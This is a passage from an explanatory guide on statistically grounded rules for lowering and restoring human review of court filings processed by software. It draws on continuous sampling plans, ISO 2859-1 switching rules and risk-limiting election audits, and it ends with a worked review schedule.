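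Low confidence scores can also burden a group. If the software gives low scores to most handwritten filings, nearly all of them will wait for a clerk while lawyers' typed documents reach the docket in minutes. The people who wait are better protected against errors, but some of them have deadlines. An office that tracks error rates by group should also track waiting times by group.

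## Rules for lowering and restoring the review rate

Once an office has decided which filings to check and how many, it needs a switching rule, fixed in advance, for when to lower the review rate and when to raise it again. Most ideas for such rules come from factory inspectors, who have worked on the problem since the 1940s, but election auditors have also contributed a useful one.

### Why the rule has to come first

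An office might accept 299 clean filings as proof of an error rate below 1%, since software at exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of passing that test. But suppose staff just keep checking until they have 299 clean filings in a row. With p for the error rate and n for the length of the run, the average number of filings this takes is

(1 − (1 − p)^n) ÷ (p × (1 − p)^n).

Software with a 1% error rate will process about 1,900 filings, on average, before it produces 299 clean ones in a row. An office that handles 1,530 filings a month and checks them all would reach that point in under six weeks. Software with a 2% error rate needs about 21,000 filings, or 14 months, but it eventually passes too. The 299 clean filings would look the same in a report to the chief clerk in both cases.

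Even a careful, honest office can weaken its test by extending the sample whenever it finds too many errors. It might plan to check 299 filings and allow no errors, find one, extend the sample to 473 and allow one, then extend it to 628 and allow two. Each test is sound on its own, but an office that tries them in turn will pass software with a 1% error rate about 9% of the time instead of 5%. If it keeps extending the sample without limit, that software is certain to pass eventually.

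A manager can also reach the same result by leaving out an error because the vendor has since fixed it, deciding that a wrong label was debatable, or restarting the count after an unusual week. Any of these choices may be reasonable at the time. Before anyone checks the first filing, the office should therefore settle what counts as an error, who decides doubtful cases, and what result lowers the review rate.

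### Tests that allow for constant looking

Staff produce the results, so forbidding them to look until the sample is complete won't work. It's easier to use a test that stays valid however often they look.

*RiLACS* (2021), a paper on election audits, distinguishes confidence intervals from confidence sequences. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval applies to a single sample. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of ranges, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The full guarantee therefore holds even if someone watches the ranges and stops at a convenient moment.

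A court could use a simple test of this kind, in which the office keeps a score that starts at 1. Each clean filing multiplies the score by 1.0081, and each error multiplies it by 0.2. The software passes if the score reaches 20.

If the software gets exactly 1% of filings wrong, the score stays the same on average, since 0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. The software therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if staff check the score after every filing. With an error rate of 2%, its chance is below 1 in 1,000.

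Each multiplier is the probability of a result at an error rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%. That is 0.998 ÷ 0.99 for a clean filing and 0.002 ÷ 0.01 for an error. The 0.2% is a guess at the error rate of good software. A poor guess makes the test slower but no less strict. The method is a one-sided version of the sequential test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, a survey of factory methods, Hryniewicz (2011) notes that such tests reach a decision with the shortest inspection runs.

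The rule can be stated as a number of filings, so staff don't have to multiply anything. The software passes after 373 clean filings, plus 200 more for each error found. A single planned test needs 299 clean filings, so being able to look at the results at any time requires 74 more checks if there are no errors.

Software with an error rate of 0.1% almost always passes within a month of full review (1,530 filings). At 0.5%, it has slightly less than a 50% chance, because it makes an error about every 200 filings and so loses credit about as fast as it earns it. An office may find that harsh for software well within the limit, but testing for a small difference takes many more filings.

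This settles when to cut review. It doesn't settle what happens afterward, and the software may get worse.

### Dodge's plan

Harold Dodge, an American pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan in 1943 for goods that come off a production line one after another. Its purpose, according to Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, was to hold the share of defective units in accepted product down to some prescribed low figure. For filings, it works like this:

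1. Check every filing until i filings in a row are clean.
2. Then check only a fraction f, chosen at random.
3. At the first error, go back to step 1.

The office needs to know how much review this involves. Write q for 1 − p, the chance that a filing is correct. Full review lasts until there is a clean run of i filings, so by the formula above it takes on average

u = (1 − q^i) ÷ (p × q^i) filings.

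During sampling, each filing has a chance f × p of being both checked and wrong, so this phase lasts v = 1 ÷ (f × p) filings on average. Over one full cycle, reviewers check all u filings and a fraction f of the v. The share reviewed is therefore (u + fv) ÷ (u + v). The top simplifies to 1 ÷ (p × q^i), and the bottom to (f + (1 − f) × q^i) ÷ (f × p × q^i). Dividing one by the other gives

share reviewed = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

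If reviewers correct every error in the filings they check, the outgoing error rate is p × (1 − share reviewed), where p is the error rate before review. The table uses a run of 100 clean filings and a 10% sample.

| True error rate | Share reviewed | Outgoing error rate, perfect reviewers | Outgoing error rate, 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 0.87% |
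| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 1.56% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 2.21% |

If reviewers catch every error, fewer errors reach the docket when the software gets 5% wrong than when it gets 1% wrong, because the worse software is almost always under full review. The error rate after review is highest, at 1.09%, when the software gets about 2.1% wrong. Dodge's plan guarantees that the rate won't exceed this maximum, and an office can choose i and f to set the limit it wants without knowing how accurate its software is.

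The guarantee assumes that reviewers notice and correct every error in the filings they check, and that errors occur independently with a constant probability. Derman, Johns and Lieberman call this last condition statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*.

The first assumption, that reviewers notice every error, matters most for a court. If they notice only 70%, the office returns to full review less often when the software is bad, and full review still misses 30% of errors. At a true error rate of 5%, the error rate after review is nearly nine times the rate promised under the plan. The plan also no longer sets a useful upper limit, because if the software got every filing wrong, 30% would still be wrong under permanent full review.

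Without independence, the plan still limits the share of filings left wrong, but the guarantee is weaker. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different limit when there is no statistical control. In the worst case, the software makes no errors during full review and nothing but errors during sampling. Each cycle then has 100 correct filings followed by an average of ten wrong ones. Reviewers catch one of the ten, so 9 filings in 110, or 8.2%, stay wrong. Hryniewicz reports that a later paper described this as the work of an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. Court software does not time its errors to avoid review, but a law firm that sends 50 badly formatted notices on an afternoon when the office is sampling could have a similar effect on a small scale.

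One of the modified plans that Derman and his colleagues proposed offers some protection by having the inspector check the rest of a segment when the item sampled from it is wrong. A clerk who finds an error while checking one filing in ten would look at the other nine, which takes about 20 minutes and may reveal a cluster of errors.

The plan makes it easy to qualify for sampling. Software that gets 5% of filings wrong will produce 100 clean ones in a row after about 3,400 filings on average, which is a little over two months for the example office. Dodge relied on sampling to catch such software quickly afterward. With a 10% sample, nine errors get through on average before reviewers catch one. A higher error rate shortens the time this takes but doesn't change the number of errors.

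The plan also returns good software to full review too readily. At an error rate of 0.5%, a single error would send an office back to full review about once every six weeks of sampling. Hryniewicz calls this the plan's weakest point, since constant switching is hard to staff. In 1951, Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, published a version that returns to full inspection only if a second error turns up within a set number of further items.

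A plan published by Belyaev in 1975 instead makes it harder to move from full inspection to sampling. Each error during full inspection adds i to the number of clean items still needed. If the error rate is 1 in i or higher, the inspector will eventually stay in full inspection for good. The betting test has the same form and adds 200 filings for each error.

### More than two review rates

Going from a 10% sample to full review multiplies the work by ten at once. In 1955, Gerald Lieberman and Herbert Solomon proposed a more gradual plan with several sampling rates. As Hryniewicz describes it, the inspector starts by checking everything, moves to the next lower rate after each run without errors, and moves back up one rate after an error.

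A plan could set review rates of 100%, one-third and one-ninth, and require 100 checks in a row without an error before each move down. If the software gets 1% of filings wrong, reviewers would check 33% of all filings over time, compared with 23% under Dodge's plan with a 10% sample. At a 2% error rate, they would check 70%, compared with 46%. These figures are calculated on Dodge's assumptions. Software needs two error-free runs to reach the lowest rate, instead of one under Dodge's plan, so mediocre software gets more review.

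The gentler return to full review lets through few extra errors if the software suddenly deteriorates. At a review rate of one-ninth, an average of eight errors get through before a reviewer catches one, and at one-third another two get through before the next catch. Ten errors therefore get through before full review resumes, only one more than under Dodge's plan, provided that the software doesn't pass another 100 checks in a row between the two catches.

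An office worried about sudden failures can use a stricter variant, also in Hryniewicz's survey, that lowers the review rate in steps but returns to full review after any error. It probably makes sense for a court to combine the two, raising the rate by a small step after a slightly bad month and returning to full review after a very bad one.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Factories that buy parts in batches use a different scheme, set out in the International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of ISO 2859-1. The standard derives from the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things it can cover.

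The inspector checks a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a permitted number of defects. The scheme therefore starts with sampling, called "normal" inspection, rather than full review. Under the American version, inspection is tightened when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches are rejected, and it returns to normal after five accepted batches in a row. Inspection can drop to the reduced level after ten accepted batches with few enough defects in total, but one rejected batch ends reduced inspection. The current ISO rules are similar but use a running score, which must reach 30 before inspection is reduced, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. The 2026 edition also allows inspectors to skip some batches when a producer's quality has been consistently good.

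The scheme protects the buyer over a series of batches, but any one decision can easily be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an office treats each week's filings as a batch, checks 50 and accepts the week if no more than one is faulty. It would accept 74% of weeks in which 2% of filings are faulty, and 91% of weeks in which 1% are. At a 2% error rate, the chance of at least two rejections in five weeks is about 40%. This is rather loose for a court, which has to answer for every week's filings.

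The rules around the samples are more useful to a court than the samples themselves. They require separate switching decisions for each kind of defect, so a clean record on document types can't reduce the checks for wrong case numbers. The ISO edition also applies the scheme separately to each production process.

The American rules also let officials choose more inspection than the rules require, but not less. Inspection can be reduced only if production is steady and an official considers the reduction desirable, and an official can restore normal inspection whenever conditions warrant. Once rejections reach the limit, tightened inspection is mandatory. A chief clerk should have the same discretion over the review of court filings.

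If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the scheme also stops sampling until someone has corrected the cause. According to Hryniewicz, the American military standard for Dodge-type plans similarly limited how long full inspection could last. Without such a limit, clerks could keep correcting bad software's errors indefinitely, and the vendor would have little reason to fix the software.

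### Election audits

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots to find out whether the reported winner won. RiLACS gives a two-candidate example in which a vote for Alice counts as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as one-half. Alice won if the average over all ballots is more than one-half. After each ballot, the auditors update a confidence sequence, which gives a range for that average, and they can stop once the whole range is above one-half. If that never happens, they count every ballot. With a 5% risk limit, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of going uncorrected.

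*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that a method with no built-in route to a full count can't limit risk at all. An office that checks 5% of its filings and has no rule for checking more can't limit its risk either. If a month's sample is ambiguous, the low rate stays in place by default. In an election audit, ambiguous evidence leads to more counting. Courts should likewise continue full review until there is strong enough evidence that the error rate isn't high.

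The California paper also proposed a much simpler safeguard: giving every race some chance of a full hand count, regardless of what the sample shows. A small local race with a 5% margin, for instance, would have a 2% chance. The paper acknowledges that this is inefficient, because correct results face a full count just as often as wrong ones. A court would do better to spread the same amount of checking over the whole month.

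An election audit also has an easier task, because the ballots don't change and the auditors are finished once they have confirmed the winner. A clerk's office gets new filings every morning and new software several times a year, so it also needs the factory rules for raising the review rate again.

### A schedule for one type of filing

If an office knew its software's error rate would never change, it would have no reason to sample. Hryniewicz reports that when the error rate is constant and costs rise in proportion to the number of items, the cheapest policy is to check everything if the rate is above the break-even point and nothing if it is below. Sampling is worthwhile only because the rate can cross that point without warning. The low review rates in the following schedule are meant to detect such a change and correct very few errors themselves.

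Suppose a county receives 1,530 notices of appearance a month, in which lawyers tell the court whom they represent, and an error costs everyone involved about $120 on average. Both figures are invented. At 86 cents a check and a 70% detection rate, review breaks even when about 1% of filings are wrong, so the office sets its error limit at 1%. The schedule doesn't cover exposed confidential data, which needs its own safeguards.

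At a 70% detection rate, the betting test has to rule out an apparent error rate of 0.7% instead of 1%. This raises the number of clean filings required from 373 to 533, and the number of extra clean filings required for each error found from 200 to 287. In the table, (P) marks a policy choice.

| Stage | Checks a month | Staff hours a month | To move down | To move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,530 | 55 | Pass the test, after at least one month (P) | |
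| Stage 1 | 460 (P) | 16.5 | Pass a new test | 5 errors found (P): full review |
| Stage 2 | 150 (P) | 5.4 | Pass a new test | 3 found (P): stage 1; 5 found (P): full review |
| Stage 3 | 76 (P) | 2.7 | | 2 found (P): stage 2; 3 found (P): full review |

The office counts the errors found in each calendar month. It moves up one stage at the end of the month, but returns to full review as soon as the count reaches the higher number. A program draws the sample every day so that a fault can't go unchecked until the end of the month. At stage 3, it draws three or four filings each working day.

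The 76 checks are the minimum number of random checks, and the office adds more for small groups of filers. The staff hours are based on an assumed 2.15 minutes per filing, which should roughly cover blind review of the samples.

Each move down requires a fresh test on filings checked since the last move. Software with a constant error rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing each test, and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three in a row. If reviewers find no errors at all, the office reaches stage 3 after about five months and three weeks and spends 93 staff hours on review instead of about 313. With a true error rate of 0.1%, it takes about seven months on average, because the occasional error adds 287 filings.

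The triggers also account for the 70% detection rate, so two errors are enough to end stage 3. The table shows the chance that one month's results move the office up at least one stage.

| True error rate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 1% | 22% | 9% | 10% |
| 2% | 77% | 35% | 29% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 90% | 75% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, an alarm at stage 3 would be extremely rare. At 0.5%, false alarms occur about once every three years, and most add less than three hours of work a month while the office stays at stage 2.

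Real deterioration is more expensive. At stage 3, reviewers check about 5% of filings and notice 70% of the errors in them, so they find one error in 29. By the time they have found three, the software has made about 86. Full review would have caught about 60 of those, so the delay costs roughly $6,900 at $120 an error. For software that normally gets 0.1% of filings wrong, staying at stage 3 instead of full review saves about $1,130 a month after allowing for the extra errors. One such failure uses up about six months of savings. If the software fails like this twice a year, the office should stay at a higher stage or find a better vendor.

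Before a software update, the office compares the old and new versions on the previous month's filings. If the new version is no worse, the office keeps its current stage and restarts any unfinished test (P). If it is worse, or if the vendor updated the software without telling anyone, the office returns to full review. After a new form or filing code takes effect, staff check the next 100 affected filings (P), whatever the stage.

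An error the vendor has fixed still counts. The fix is a software change, so it goes through the same comparison as any other.

If the software hasn't passed after three months of full review (P), the office takes the errors to the vendor. Software with an error rate of 0.5% has about a 63% chance of passing by then, so missing the deadline doesn't prove the software is bad. The office should read the errors before deciding whether to switch the software off for this type of filing.

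Each return to full review also gives bad software another 5% chance of passing. After a second return within a year, the office could raise the target score from 20 to 100 (P), which cuts that chance to 1% but requires 819 clean filings instead of 533.

The 1% limit and the 5% risk of passing bad software are policy choices as well, though the limit follows from the harm the office assumes. The 70% is a measurement, which the office has to keep up to date by planting errors. If it fell to 50%, the test would require 747 clean filings plus 402 for each error found, and the office would have to recalculate its triggers.

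Another office could reasonably choose 300 checks for stage 1, or accept more false alarms for quicker detection. The chief clerk should sign and date the choices before the first test begins. The office can revise them later, but a revision that makes it easier to cut review should apply only to filings that nobody has checked yet.
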